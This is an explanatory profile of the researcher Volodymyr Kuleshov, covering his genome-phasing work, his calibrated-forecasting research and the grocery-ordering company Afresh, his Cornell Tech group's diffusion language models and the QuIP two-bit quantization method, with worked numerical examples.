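# Volodymyr Kuleshov: his career and research, from Stanford to Cornell Tech

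## Early studies, genome sequencing and the Stanford doctorate

Volodymyr Kuleshov is a machine-learning researcher at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's New York City campus, and in Cornell's computer science department. He also co-founded Afresh, which makes food-ordering software for grocery stores, and Inception, which builds language models that refine many words at once instead of writing them one after another. He began in mathematics and game theory, then worked on genome sequencing and earned a doctorate at Stanford before turning to the reliability of the probabilities that machine-learning models attach to their predictions. His research group at Cornell has since worked on generative models of text and DNA.

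Kuleshov studied mathematics and computer science at McGill University in Montreal, where he wrote two early papers with professors. *On the efficiency of markets with two-sided proportional allocation mechanisms* (2010), written with Adrian Vetta, concerns markets for a divisible good such as network bandwidth, in which buyers and sellers each submit a single number and a fixed rule divides the good proportionally. Strategic bidding can reduce the total value such a market creates, but Kuleshov and Vetta proved that when marginal costs are convex, the market still achieves at least about 59% of the maximum. The other paper, a manuscript with the reinforcement-learning researcher Doina Precup, compared algorithms for bandit problems, which involve choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and balancing trying new options against using the best one so far. In their simulations,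 simple rules, such as taking the best option so far but choosing at random a small share of the time, often beat algorithms with much stronger theoretical guarantees. Game theory remained a sideline for Kuleshov at Stanford, where his home page lists a 2015 paper with Okke Schrijvers on inferring players' preferences in games.

### Phasing and synthetic long reads

The genomics research addressed phasing, or haplotyping, which means working out which genetic variants lie together on the same copy of a chromosome. A person has two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and the copies differ at many sites. Standard DNA sequencing can show that a site has an A on one copy and a G on the other, but not which copy has which.

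Suppose a gene contains two damaging variants 6,000 bases apart. If both are on the same copy of the gene, the other copy is intact and the person may be healthy, but if each copy has one, neither works. The sequencers that dominated the market read fragments of under 150 bases, so no read covers both variants, and the two cases produce the same data. Huang, Tu and Lu (2017), in *Recent Advances in Experimental Whole Genome Haplotyping Methods*, note that even reads taken in pairs from the two ends of a longer piece link sites at most 3,500 bases apart. With *k* unlinked sites there are 2^(*k*−1) possible pairs of haplotypes, or 512 for ten sites.

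A machine that reads longer stretches would solve this directly, but in the early 2010s such machines were costly and error-prone. Illumina's short-read sequencers were cheap and accurate, and according to Krol (2015), in *10X Genomics Announces a High-Throughput Platform for Synthetic Long Reads*, they produced well over 90% of all DNA data. Synthetic long reads keep the short-read machine and change what goes into it:

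1. The laboratory breaks the DNA into fragments of roughly 10,000 bases and dilutes them across many wells, so that each well holds a small random share of the genome.
2. A chemical copying reaction, long-range PCR, multiplies the fragments inside each well.
3. The laboratory cuts the copies into short pieces and attaches a barcode to each, a short DNA tag that identifies the well.
4. The contents of all the wells go through an ordinary short-read sequencer together.
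5. Software sorts the reads by barcode and reconstructs the original fragments from reads that overlap.

The method depends on the dilution. Suppose a well contains, on average, 0.02 fragments covering a given site. By the Poisson distribution, which describes rare random events, only about 1% of the wells that contain the site contain it twice, and in half of those both fragments come from the same parental copy. Reads with the same barcode from the same region therefore almost always come from one chromosome copy. In the example above, a single 8,000-base fragment spanning both variants would settle the question.

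Jay Flatley, then Illumina's chief executive, said in an interview with Xconomy that the reads averaged 7,000 to 8,000 bases, with a maximum of 13,000 (*Illumina CEO Jay Flatley on Diagnostics, the $1K Genome & China*, 2013). Illumina advertised a quality score of Q50 or better in *Rich Pipeline Delivers the Most Comprehensive End-to-End Solutions for Next-Generation Sequencing*. Q50 means one wrong base in 100,000, or about one error in every ten full-length reads.

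Fragments of this size still do not phase a whole genome. Overlapping fragments chain variants together into a block, and the block ends wherever the next variant lies too far away or no fragment happens to bridge the gap. Kuleshov's contribution was a statistical method for joining the blocks. It relies on a fact of inheritance: people receive chromosomes in long stretches, so certain combinations of neighbouring variants are common in a population and others are rare. Two adjacent blocks, one with haplotypes *a*₁ and *a*₂ and the other with *b*₁ and *b*₂, can fit together in only two ways. A reference panel of already phased genomes gives a frequency *P* for each combination, and the odds in favour of the first arrangement are

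*P*(*a*₁*b*₁) × *P*(*a*₂*b*₂) ÷ [*P*(*a*₁*b*₂) × *P*(*a*₂*b*₁)].

If the first arrangement has frequencies of 0.30 and 0.25 and the second has 0.02 and 0.03, the odds are 125 to 1 in favor of the first. These numbers are invented, and real phasing programs use a fuller model that treats each chromosome as a mosaic of pieces from the panel. Population statistics are nearly useless for a variant that hardly anyone else has, but a physical fragment links rare variants as easily as common ones, so the statistics only have to fill the gaps the fragments leave.

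Kuleshov, Xie and colleagues published the combined method in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2014 as *Whole-genome haplotyping using long reads and statistical methods*. They applied it to three human genomes and phased 99% of the single-nucleotide variants, the places where one DNA letter differs, in blocks of 0.2 to 1 million bases. The method needed about 30 billion bases of sequencing on top of a standard run that had read the genome 50 times over, an increase of roughly a fifth. The team also used the phased genome to find hundreds of regions where the two chromosome copies have different patterns of methylation, a chemical marking that affects gene activity.

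Huang and colleagues cite a 2012 dilution method that phased 92% of variants, with typical blocks of about 0.5 million bases in one sample and 1 million in another. The gain was therefore mainly in the share of variants phased. The 99% figure counts variants placed in any block. The longest human chromosome has about 250 million bases, so hundreds of joins between blocks remain undecided. These gaps make it harder to trace a whole chromosome to one parent, though they matter little for two variants in one gene. A wrong statistical join is worse than a missing one because it swaps the two copies from that point to the end of the block.

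The same year, Kuleshov published a second phasing algorithm, ProbHap, as sole author of *Probabilistic single-individual haplotyping*. ProbHap works from one person's reads without a population panel. *PWHATSHAP*, a paper on a competing program, includes ProbHap as one of three tools chosen for comparison. It describes ProbHap as a probabilistic graphical model that finds the exact optimum of its likelihood function, whereas some competing tools find only a good approximation.

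### Moleculo

Kuleshov spent 2012–2013 away from the doctorate at Moleculo, which was commercialising synthetic long reads. Instrument Business Outlook's *Illumina Makes Read Length–Related Purchase and Discloses 2012 Sales* describes a company with six employees, established in 2012 as a spin-out from Stephen Quake's Stanford laboratory. Illumina announced in January 2013 that it had bought Moleculo. Flatley argued to Xconomy that rival long-read technologies compromised on accuracy, throughput or cost, while Moleculo's needed about one extra lane on a HiSeq machine, Illumina's main instrument, for a full human genome. He thought that about 10% of the sequencing market really wanted long reads.

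The first product followed in July. SelectScience's *Illumina Announces Phasing Analysis Service for Human Whole-Genome Sequencing* (2013) describes an add-on to the company's genome sequencing service, with results within twelve weeks. It reduced the need to sequence a person's parents too, which had been a standard way to get phase information. Kuleshov says he wrote the algorithms behind the service. Illumina's *fPS References* (2015) is consistent with this, as it lists the 2014 paper first, ahead of standard tools for read alignment and statistical phasing and a catalogue of variation in 1,092 human genomes. Illumina also sold the laboratory procedure as a kit, *TruSeq Synthetic Long-Read*, for phasing human genomes and assembling the genomes of any species.

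The start-up 10X Genomics announced a competing synthetic long-read platform in January 2015, as Krol reported. The older approach required separate preparation of each well, and Huang and colleagues judged such methods labour-intensive and costly. The newer technique replaced wells with about 100,000 microscopic droplets, started from a billionth of a gram of DNA, and phased more than 95% of variants in typical blocks of 0.8 to 2.8 million bases. By 2017, droplets offered longer blocks for less labour, though the share of variants phased was no higher than in the 2014 study.

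Back at Stanford, Kuleshov applied the same kind of reads to a harder problem, sequencing gut bacteria. A gut sample contains hundreds of genomes, many of them closely related, and short reads from one species are easy to confuse with those from another. In *Synthetic long-read sequencing reveals intraspecies diversity in the human microbiome*, Kuleshov, Jiang and colleagues (2015) sequenced a human gut sample with both synthetic long reads and standard short reads, and wrote software to assemble the long reads and separate the strains. They identified 178 bacterial species, 51 of which short reads alone had missed. The assembly included 22 continuous stretches of over a million bases, a substantial part of a typical bacterial genome. The team also found distinct haplotypes spanning hundreds of thousands of bases within single species, which means that several strains of the same species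 were living together. Because the sample came from one person, the results give little indication of how much diversity other people carry.

### A database compiled by machine

Kuleshov's last large genomics project dealt mainly with collecting published findings. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many people to find variants that occur more often with a given trait or disease. Researchers had published about 2,500 to 3,000 of these studies by the late 2010s, and expert curators were copying the findings into databases by hand. In *A machine-compiled database of genome-wide association studies*, Kuleshov, Ding and colleagues (2019) automated this work with a system called GWASkb. For each finding, it extracts the variant's standard identifier, the trait, and the *p*-value, a measure of how easily chance alone could produce the result.

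Training such a system would normally require thousands of examples labelled by hand. The team instead used data programming, a technique developed by Alexander Ratner, Christopher Ré and others at Stanford. A programmer writes rough rules that vote on whether a candidate is correct. For a trait name, one rule checks whether the phrase appears in the paper's title, and another whether it is shorter than five characters. The rules can be unreliable and can contradict each other. A statistical model estimates each rule's accuracy from how often it agrees with the rest, without using any correct answers, and weights the votes accordingly. Suppose a rule that is right 90% of the time votes yes and one that is right 60% of the time votes no. If the two err independently and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 9 to 1.5, or 6 to 1, in favour of yes. GWASkb's classifiers needed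 between 4 and 12 rules each.

The team ran the system on 589 open-access papers, about a quarter of the studies in the GWAS Catalog, a leading hand-made database. It produced 6,422 associations. Recall, the share of known findings that the system recovered, depends on how strictly one judges the trait:

| Hand-made database | Associations available in the 589 papers | Recovered, trait at least roughly right | Recovered, trait exactly right |
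|---|---|---|---|
| GWAS Catalog | 4,023 | 3,245 (81%) | 2,762 (69%) |
| GWAS Central | 3,008 | 2,487 (82%) | 1,890 (63%) |

Most of the misses were variants that a paper mentioned only in its running text, since the system took variants and *p*-values from tables.

Precision, the share of extracted findings that are correct, was harder to establish, because 2,959 of the associations appeared in neither database. The team checked 100 of these by hand. Seven were errors, and five belonged to earlier studies that the source paper only cited. The other 88 met the system's specification, but 44 of them had not held up in all the groups of people studied, and the GWAS Catalog deliberately leaves such results out. Kuleshov and colleagues give a precision of 78–94%. The upper figure comes from counting 12 of the 100 as wrong. The lower figure looks slightly too high, because counting the 44 unconfirmed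 results as wrong too gives 56 in 100 and an overall precision of about 74%. *A Machine-Compiled Database of Genetic Disease* (Kuleshov, Hancock and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the work, had reported 92% precision and 81% recall, close to the upper end of both later ranges.

So a careful curator would have rejected or never entered roughly half of the new associations. The team recommended that people check every automatic extraction, which they expected to be much faster than finding the associations. The system also left out details that geneticists need, including the size of each effect and the ancestry of the people studied.

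### The doctorate and its supervisors

Accounts differ on who supervised Kuleshov's doctorate. His Stanford page names Serafim Batzoglou and Michael Snyder, the senior partners in the genomics work, and the computer scientists Christopher Ré and Percy Liang. It describes his time with Stefano Ermon, another Stanford computer scientist, as a postdoc. Later profiles list Ermon among his doctoral advisers, and press reports have called Kuleshov a former student of Ermon's.

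The publication record supports the first account and suggests how the second arose. By 2015 Kuleshov had published with Batzoglou, Snyder and Liang. Two papers from that year were with Liang, one on making a model's stated probabilities trustworthy and the other on factorising tensors, which are many-dimensional tables of numbers. The first papers with Ermon, four of them, date from 2017, and Kuleshov seems to have defended the thesis around 2018. The collaboration with Ermon therefore probably began while Kuleshov was still a student and continued through the postdoc. The two were still publishing together in 2025, when the page *Volodymyr Kuleshov* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a joint paper on calibrated forecasts. Kuleshov's own page dates from soon after the postdoc and is the better guide to the formal arrangement, so Ermon is best described as a postdoctoral supervisor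 and long-term co-author. Kuleshov's later biographies also mention the Arthur Samuel award, Stanford's prize for the best doctoral thesis in computer science.

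## Calibrated forecasts and the founding of Afresh

Many machine-learning models output probabilities that do not match how often the predicted events happen. Kuleshov worked on correcting these probabilities from 2015, when he was a doctoral student, through his postdoc with Stefano Ermon and into his first years at Cornell. The problem arises in practice at Afresh, founded in the same period, whose software has to determine how much fresh food a store should order without knowing the next day's demand.

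### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if events forecast with probability *p* happen in a fraction *p* of cases. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Calibration is easy to achieve and nearly useless on its own. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A useful forecast must also be sharp, which means giving probabilities near 0 or 1 for yes-or-no events and narrow ranges for quantities. A sharp forecast still needs to be calibrated, because a narrow range that usually misses the true value is overconfident.

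Kuleshov and Liang (2015), in *Calibrated Structured Prediction*, illustrate the trade-off with three equally common inputs. The first always has outcome 0, the second always has outcome 1, and the third has either with equal chance. The average squared error of any forecaster splits into three parts:

squared error = uncertainty − sharpness + calibration error.

Uncertainty is the variance of the outcome, 0.25 here, and no forecaster can change it. If cases are grouped by the forecast they receive, sharpness is the variance of the true frequency across groups. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its true frequency.

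| Forecasts for the three inputs | Sharpness | Calibration error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.03 | 0.113 |

The uncalibrated forecaster in the last row has the lowest error because it gives each of the three inputs a different probability. Replacing its 0.2 with 0, its 0.8 with 1 and its 0.4 with 0.5 reduces the error to 0.083, the lowest possible. This process, called recalibration, uses held-out data to adjust a trained model's predicted probabilities without changing the model.

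The 2015 paper applied the idea to structured prediction, in which the output has many parts, such as a word made of letters. There are too many possible words to check the calibration of each. The user therefore chooses which events to check, such as whether the whole word is right or whether its third letter is, and a second, simpler model learns from held-out examples how often such events turn out to be true. Kuleshov and Liang tested this on a handwriting recogniser that read 45% of words correctly. Recalibration cut the squared error of its confidence in whole words by about 80%. Nearly all of that gain came from the word's length and whether it appeared in a dictionary, neither of which the recogniser used. Recalibrating with the gap between the recogniser's best and second-best readings cut the error by only 38%.

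One reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, was "somewhat skeptical and confused" about its purpose. To the reviewer, calibration seemed a natural concern for weather forecasts, where the user sees the probability itself. The later work on food ordering shows more clearly why calibration matters, because a wrong probability there leads directly to a wrong order.

### Forecasting against an adversary

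Recalibration on held-out data assumes that new cases will resemble the held-out ones, which may not be true of patients who arrive at a hospital during an outbreak. Kuleshov and Ermon (2016), in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, gave a method for yes-or-no events that works without this assumption, even if an opponent chooses the data to defeat it. They presented it at the AAAI conference in 2017.

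Game theorists had already found randomised forecasting rules that stay calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. These rules use only past outcomes, not information about the present case, so on the repeating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 they settle on 0.5. Kuleshov and Ermon's algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and runs a separate copy of such a rule in each. The original model's forecast for a new case selects the bin, the rule in that bin issues the final probability, and the outcome then updates only that rule. The algorithm thus retains information from the original model, whose forecast determines which past outcomes the rule uses.

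In the long run the calibration error falls below a chosen tolerance *ε*, and the average loss is at most *ε* worse than the original model's. The bound on the loss holds only if the loss is "proper", meaning that forecasting the true probability minimises the expected loss. Suppose the outcomes repeat 0, 0, 1. A calibrated forecaster must settle on 1/3, for an average absolute error of 4/9, while a constant forecast of 0 has an absolute error of only 1/3. Under squared error, which is proper, the calibrated forecast does better, with 2/9 against 1/3 for the constant 0. Kuleshov and Ermon proved that no recalibration method can always preserve accuracy under an improper loss. To guarantee its results against an adversary, the algorithm needs about 1/*ε* times the memory of a single rule and converges more slowly by a factor of 1/√*ε*.

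They tried the algorithm on a question-answering system and on genetic data from 3,443 people, 1,963 of whom had type 1 diabetes. The diabetes classifier's raw scores were well calibrated only between 0.4 and 0.6. After recalibration they were close to correct across the whole range, and the squared error was within 0.01 of the original. In a simulation, an opponent set each outcome to contradict the latest forecast while the original model supplied pure noise. The algorithm soon became calibrated but, as expected without useful information, not very accurate.

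Kuleshov's Stanford page lists several other papers he wrote with Ermon in these years. They cover improving low-resolution audio with neural networks, models that combine classification with generation, and learning from the laws of physics instead of labelled examples.

### Recalibrating forecasts of quantities

A store needs to forecast the quantity its customers will demand. A full forecast is a cumulative distribution *F*, which gives the probability that demand will be *y* or less, for every number *y*. Its *p*-quantile is the amount for which the forecast gives a probability *p* that demand will be no higher. The forecast is calibrated if, for every *p*, demand is at or below the *p*-quantile in a fraction *p* of cases.

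Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, showed how to recalibrate any model that produces such forecasts:

1. Take a trained model and a set of held-out cases with known outcomes.
2. For each case, record the cumulative probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If demand was 40 and the model put the chance of 40 or less at 0.7, record 0.7.
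3. For each level *p*, calculate the fraction of recorded values at or below *p*. In a calibrated model this fraction equals *p*.
4. Fit a map *R* from stated levels to observed fractions. *R* must never decrease, and the recommended technique, isotonic regression, finds the best-fitting curve under that condition alone.
5. For each new forecast, replace *F*(*y*) with *R*(*F*(*y*)).

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the stated 95% quantile, step 5 relabels that quantile as 80%. The proof takes one line. Suppose *R*(*p*) is the true probability that an outcome *Y* stays within the stated *p*-quantile, and that *R* is continuous and strictly increasing. Then, for every *u* between 0 and 1,

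P(*R*(*F*(*Y*)) ≤ *u*) = P(*F*(*Y*) ≤ *R*⁻¹(*u*)) = *R*(*R*⁻¹(*u*)) = *u*.

In practice *R* is an estimate, so the guarantee requires enough held-out data. It also requires all cases, past and future, to be independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The guarantee covers only calibration. Correcting ranges that were too narrow widens them, which makes the forecast less sharp.

The team tested the method on eight standard datasets of 194 to 8,192 examples. They measured calibration error by adding up the squared gaps between stated levels and observed fractions. For a neural network with dropout, which switches off random units to generate a spread of predictions, recalibration reduced the average error across the datasets from 0.125 to 0.030. Concrete dropout and deep ensembles, two rival techniques that change the network itself, averaged 0.146 and 0.126, and the recalibrated network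 beat both on every dataset. For Bayesian linear regression, a much simpler model, the error fell on six datasets and rose slightly on two. Kuleshov and colleagues advised fitting *R* on separate data, but they reused the training set in these experiments because they had seen no significant overfitting. They measured the errors on separate test data.

One experiment used daily sales of a single grocery item in four stores. Most actual sales fell outside the original model's 90% range, while the recalibrated range contained about 90% of them. The team then simulated a store that bought the item for $1.29, sold it for $1.99 and threw away unsold units after five days. Ordering by the recalibrated forecasts earned $61,690 per store, 1–3% more than ordering by deep ensembles ($60,894) or concrete dropout ($60,082). The comparison does not include the same network without recalibration, so it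 does not show how much recalibration contributed.

### Afresh

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* used groceries as an example because of its connection to Afresh. Nathan Fenner, the second author, co-founded the company, and the paper lists Afresh as an affiliation for both Fenner and Kuleshov. Afresh's website also presents the work as the company's research.

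Matt Schwartz, Afresh's chief executive, entered Stanford's business school in 2015 determined to found a company by graduation, according to the Stanford teaching case *Afresh Technologies* (Foster and Melvin, 2022). His classmate Fenner wanted to apply new technology where few others had. They settled on fresh food and founded Afresh in 2017 with Kuleshov, whom the recruitment site Otta lists as co-founder and chief technologist.

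Fenner told NVIDIA's AI podcast that existing ordering software, built for goods that keep, worked less well for fresh food. Some large chains ordered fresh food without software. In YesPress' *The Fresh Food Obsessive Running a $181M AI Company*, Schwartz recalled that they were using "paper and pen". A store can sell extra cans the next week, but extra strawberries spoil, and too few mean lost sales. The right order for fresh food therefore depends on how uncertain demand is as well as on its average.

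Suppose a missed sale costs a shop 3 and a spoiled item costs 1. Stocking one more item saves 3 if demand exceeds the present stock and wastes 1 if it does not. The shop should therefore add items until the probability that demand stays within the stock reaches 3/(3+1), or 75%, which is the 75% quantile of demand. Now suppose that on held-out data the model's "75%" level covers demand on only 60% of days and its "85%" level covers it on 75%, so *R*(0.75) = 0.60 and *R*(0.85) = 0.75. The shop should then order at the level labelled 85%. Stopping at the level labelled 75% would lose money, because demand exceeds that stock on 40% of days and the next item would save 1.2 on average and waste 0.6.

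### Planning with a calibrated model

Real ordering decisions are linked, because today's leftovers are part of tomorrow's stock. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues from Stanford and Afresh studied this kind of planning in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions and uses that model to plan. They added one step that recalibrates the learned model on held-out experience before each round of planning.

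Inaccurate probabilities distort expected rewards. If an action has an 80% chance of leading to a good state (worth +1) and otherwise leads to a bad one (worth −1), it is worth 0.6 on average. If a model puts the chance at 60%, the calculated value falls to 0.2, and the planner may wrongly reject the action. Malik and colleagues proved that, with finitely many states, a calibrated model gives the correct value for any fixed plan.

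Their inventory experiment used the 100 best-selling items of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain, with 29 months of sales for training and three for testing. Each day the planner sampled 5,000 possible sequences of orders over the next five days and placed the first order from the best sequence. The aim was to minimise the sum of spoiled items and unmet demand.

| | Recalibrated model | Same model, not recalibrated | Rule: stock 1.5 times expected demand |
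|---|---|---|---|
| Units shipped | 332,150 | 319,692 | 338,011 |
| Spoiled | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Unmet demand | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Total loss | 16,793 | 20,506 | 25,516 |

Malik and colleagues report a 14% improvement from recalibration, but these totals give 18%. The original model ordered too little. Recalibration led to about 8,000 fewer missed sales but about 4,300 more spoiled items, which more than doubled the waste. Waste was still 45% lower than under the simple rule. The experiment also treated recorded sales as demand, although a store that runs out of an item records fewer sales than it could have made.

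Recalibration also raised the total reward in a bandit problem built from census data, from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200. It made no real difference on artificial data that fitted the original model's assumptions, where there was little to correct. On a simulated running robot, the recalibrated planner approached the best known performance with half as many samples as the previous leading method. The team acknowledged that an uncalibrated model can still plan well if it ranks the possible actions correctly.

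### Afresh's reach

Foster and Melvin report that in early 2022 Afresh had a valuation of $121 million and agreements with chains with a combined 3,100 stores. It expected to be running in 4,000 to 5,000 stores by the end of that year. This seems to have been optimistic, since the software was in 3,000 stores in October 2024, according to SP-Edge's *AFresh*.

Later growth seems to have come largely from covering more of each store. The company began with produce and added meat, seafood and deli in 2023. The most recent count, from Fundup's company database entry *Afresh*, is 12,500 departments in 40 US states. One store can contain several departments, so this count is not comparable with the earlier store counts. The entry also records $34 million of new funding in April 2026. In July 2026 Balls Food Stores, a Kansas City grocer, chose Afresh for ordering across the entire store (Ohlemeier,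 2026, *Balls Food Stores Chooses Afresh for Full-Store Ordering*).

The food-waste figures are the company's own, and none is clearly from 2025 or 2026. Afresh claims that its software reduces waste in stores by 25–45%, according to SP-Edge. Any such percentage depends heavily on how a store ordered before, as the 2019 simulation illustrates. An undated company profile on an investor's site, Innovation Endeavors' *Afresh Technologies*, reports 34 million pounds of food saved on $1.6 billion of produce orders, or about one pound for every $47 ordered.

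It is unclear when Kuleshov's active role at Afresh ended. The 2018 and 2019 papers list Afresh as an affiliation, but a 2022 paper lists only Cornell. Otta's profile, from August 2022 or later, still lists Kuleshov as chief technologist alongside the Cornell post. An undated management list from the investment platform MicroVentures includes Schwartz and Fenner but not Kuleshov. Most likely, Kuleshov stepped back at some point after moving to Cornell and remains a co-founder without a management position.

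### Errors that averages hide

Kuleshov and Liang warned in 2015 that calibration on average allows large errors in particular groups as long as they cancel out. If a model is 75% confident in its predictions of two letters, and is right half the time on one and always on the other, its confidence is calibrated over the pair but wrong for each letter. In the invented shop, the "75%" level might cover demand on 65% of ordinary days but only 40% of days before a holiday. If one day in five comes before a holiday, the average is 60%. The map *R* applies the same correction to both kinds of day, which is too small before holidays and too large on ordinary days.

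*Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2022), which Kuleshov wrote with Shachi Deshpande, a student at Cornell, and which first appeared in 2021, addresses a stronger property called distribution calibration. This requires that, among all cases that receive the same forecast *F*, the outcomes follow *F*. The method summarises each forecast by nine of its quantiles, and a small neural network, trained on held-out data, learns what outcomes tend to occur after forecasts of that shape. Wide and narrow forecasts can therefore receive different corrections. The shop would benefit if its model already made different forecasts before holidays, but if the forecasts were identical, no correction based on them alone could separate the two kinds of day.

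Kuleshov and Deshpande proved that calibration error shrinks toward zero as held-out data grow, and that the overall loss ends up no worse than the original model's, provided the network learns the distribution of outcomes well. They scored forecasts with a quantile loss, for which lower is better. On a small dataset about yachts, the 2018 method improved a linear model's score only from 2.43 to 2.37, while the new one reached 0.35. Most of the new method's gains were far smaller. The 2018 method made some deep ensembles worse, raising the loss on a car fuel-economy dataset from 3.55 to 5.20, whereas the new method left it almost unchanged at 3.53.

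In *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, Wessel and Allen (2026) tested both methods on forecasts of German electricity prices, which occasionally fall below zero. Every method was well calibrated over all hours. But for hours with negative prices, neither method reduced the calibration error, which was 0.061 without recalibration, 0.064 with the 2018 method and 0.129 with the 2022 one. Exact distribution calibration would rule this out, so the problem comes from estimating it from limited data. Wessel and Allen reduced the error to 0.005 by splitting the range of prices into intervals, applying the 2018 method within each, and rescaling the results to fit together. This made accuracy over all hours about 2% worse than with no recalibration.

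Changing data are a separate problem, since a map fitted to last year's customers may be wrong for this year's. According to the 2018 paper, such a shift can make recalibrated forecasts worse than the originals. The adversarial method of 2017 doesn't need a stable distribution, but it handles only outcomes that fall into categories. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) addresses the same problem for quantities, and *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026), which cites the 2017 paper, is part of a continuing search for better algorithms. Wessel and Allen used a simpler remedy, refitting every method each week on the previous 182 days. A short window keeps the correction current but contains few rare events. If prices were negative in 3.4% of hours, as in 2020, the window would include only about 150 negative prices.

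## The research group at Cornell Tech

Kuleshov was at Cornell by September 2020, when an undergraduate there joined the work on calibrated forecasts. The American Technion Society's *NSF Backs Two Rising Stars at Jacobs Institute* (2022) lists him as an assistant professor at the Joan and Irwin Jacobs Technion-Cornell Institute. The institute, part of Cornell Tech, is a joint venture between Cornell and the Technion, a university in Haifa. Kuleshov's papers give his affiliation as Cornell's computer science department, which also has tenure-track posts on the New York City campus, according to Cornell University's *Professor Positions* (2024).

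The Kuleshov Group's website offers an open course, Applied Machine Learning, which has its own online textbook and follows CS 5785, an introductory machine learning course at Cornell Tech. A second course covers deep generative models, which learn from examples to produce new text, images or other data.

Generative models have also become the group's main subject. Shachi Deshpande worked on calibration, but most later members have worked on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Subham Sahoo was first author of the group's 2024 paper on masked diffusion, in which a model learns to fill in hidden tokens. Marianne Arriola led the development of a 2025 method for generating text in blocks. In the second year of a doctorate under Kuleshov, Arriola also listed biomedicine among other interests. Guanghan Wang has worked on letting models revise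 tokens they have already chosen, and Gilad Turok on calculating the exact probability a model assigns to a text. Yair Schiff worked first on DNA, then on steering and correcting diffusion models. Schiff, Arriola, Turok and Wang were still at Cornell in autumn 2026, when they wrote a survey of the field with Kuleshov (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*). The undergraduate from 2020 left the group in 2023 and went on to a doctorate at Georgia Tech.

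Two Cornell professors appear repeatedly as co-authors. Alexander Rush worked on masked diffusion and the privacy of text databases. Christopher De Sa worked on Turok's project and on compressing language models.

### Two bits per weight

A language model's weights are the numbers it multiplies its inputs by, and computers usually store each one in 16 bits. At that precision, Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model with 70 billion weights, takes up about 140 gigabytes. At two bits per weight, it would take up about 17.5 gigabytes and fit on a single graphics card. Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed in *QuIP* how to round a trained model's weights to two bits without retraining it and still have a usable model.

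Two bits can represent only four values. If one weight is much larger than the others, the four values must be spread widely enough to cover it, and the small weights get rounded to values far from their own. In an invented example, the weights are 8, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.2. Four evenly spaced values from −8 to 8 are −8, −2.67, 2.67 and 8. The three small weights become 2.67 or −2.67, and the squared errors add up to 17.3.

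QuIP first mixes the weights so that they are closer in size. One suitable mixture replaces *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* with

½(*a*+*b*+*c*+*d*), ½(*a*−*b*+*c*−*d*), ½(*a*+*b*−*c*−*d*) and ½(*a*−*b*−*c*+*d*).

The mixture turns the example into 4.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 4.0. With four values evenly spaced from −4.2 to 4.2, all of these round to 4.2. Applying the same mixture to the rounded numbers undoes it and gives 8.4, 0, 0 and 0, and the squared errors now add up to only 0.4. The mixture is orthogonal, so it preserves the sum of squares, and undoing it doesn't increase the total squared error from rounding.

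Chee and colleagues call evened-out weights incoherent. A table of weights is *μ*-incoherent if no entry is larger than *μ* times the root mean square of all the entries. In the example, mixing lowers *μ* from 2.0 to 1.05. QuIP draws its orthogonal mixtures at random, which makes almost any table incoherent with high probability. The model can regenerate the mixtures from a stored seed, but it must also apply them whenever it runs, and applying a full random mixture would be slow. QuIP therefore builds each mixture from two smaller ones. For a layer with 8,192 inputs, combining mixtures of size 64 and 128 cuts the multiplications from about 67 million to 1.6 million.

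The rounding itself is designed to protect the layer's output, not each separate weight. If *W* is the original table, *Ŵ* the rounded one and *x* an input, QuIP tries to minimise the average of

‖(*Ŵ* − *W*)*x*‖²

over the inputs that the layer receives on 128 passages of web text. It rounds one column of weights at a time and corrects each column for the errors already made. Suppose two inputs are always equal, both weights are 0.4, and only whole numbers are available. Rounding each to the nearest gives 0 and 0, so the layer ignores an input it should multiply by 0.8 in total. With the correction, the first weight still becomes 0, but its error of 0.4 passes to the second, which becomes 0.8 and rounds to 1. The total is off by 0.2 instead of 0.8.

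This correction can't help if the inputs are uncorrelated, because one weight then can't make up for an error in another. Mixing the inputs as well as the weights makes that case unlikely. Chee and colleagues proved that their correction is the best of those calculated from the inputs alone, and that it is equivalent to an existing method, OPTQ. On the smaller models of Meta's OPT family, it should reduce the average error by at least 35% compared with nearest rounding. The proof assumes that weights can be rounded to any whole number. The team constructed a case with a limited set of values in which nearest rounding does better, but they did not see this problem in practice.

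The table gives the results for Llama 2 70B. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. ARC Easy is a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Bits per weight | Perplexity, OPTQ | Perplexity, QuIP | ARC Easy, OPTQ | ARC Easy, QuIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| 4 | 3.60 | 3.53 | 59.0% | 59.8% |
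| 3 | 4.91 | 3.85 | 54.4% | 59.8% |
| 2 | 123.91 | 6.33 | 25.3% | 54.4% |

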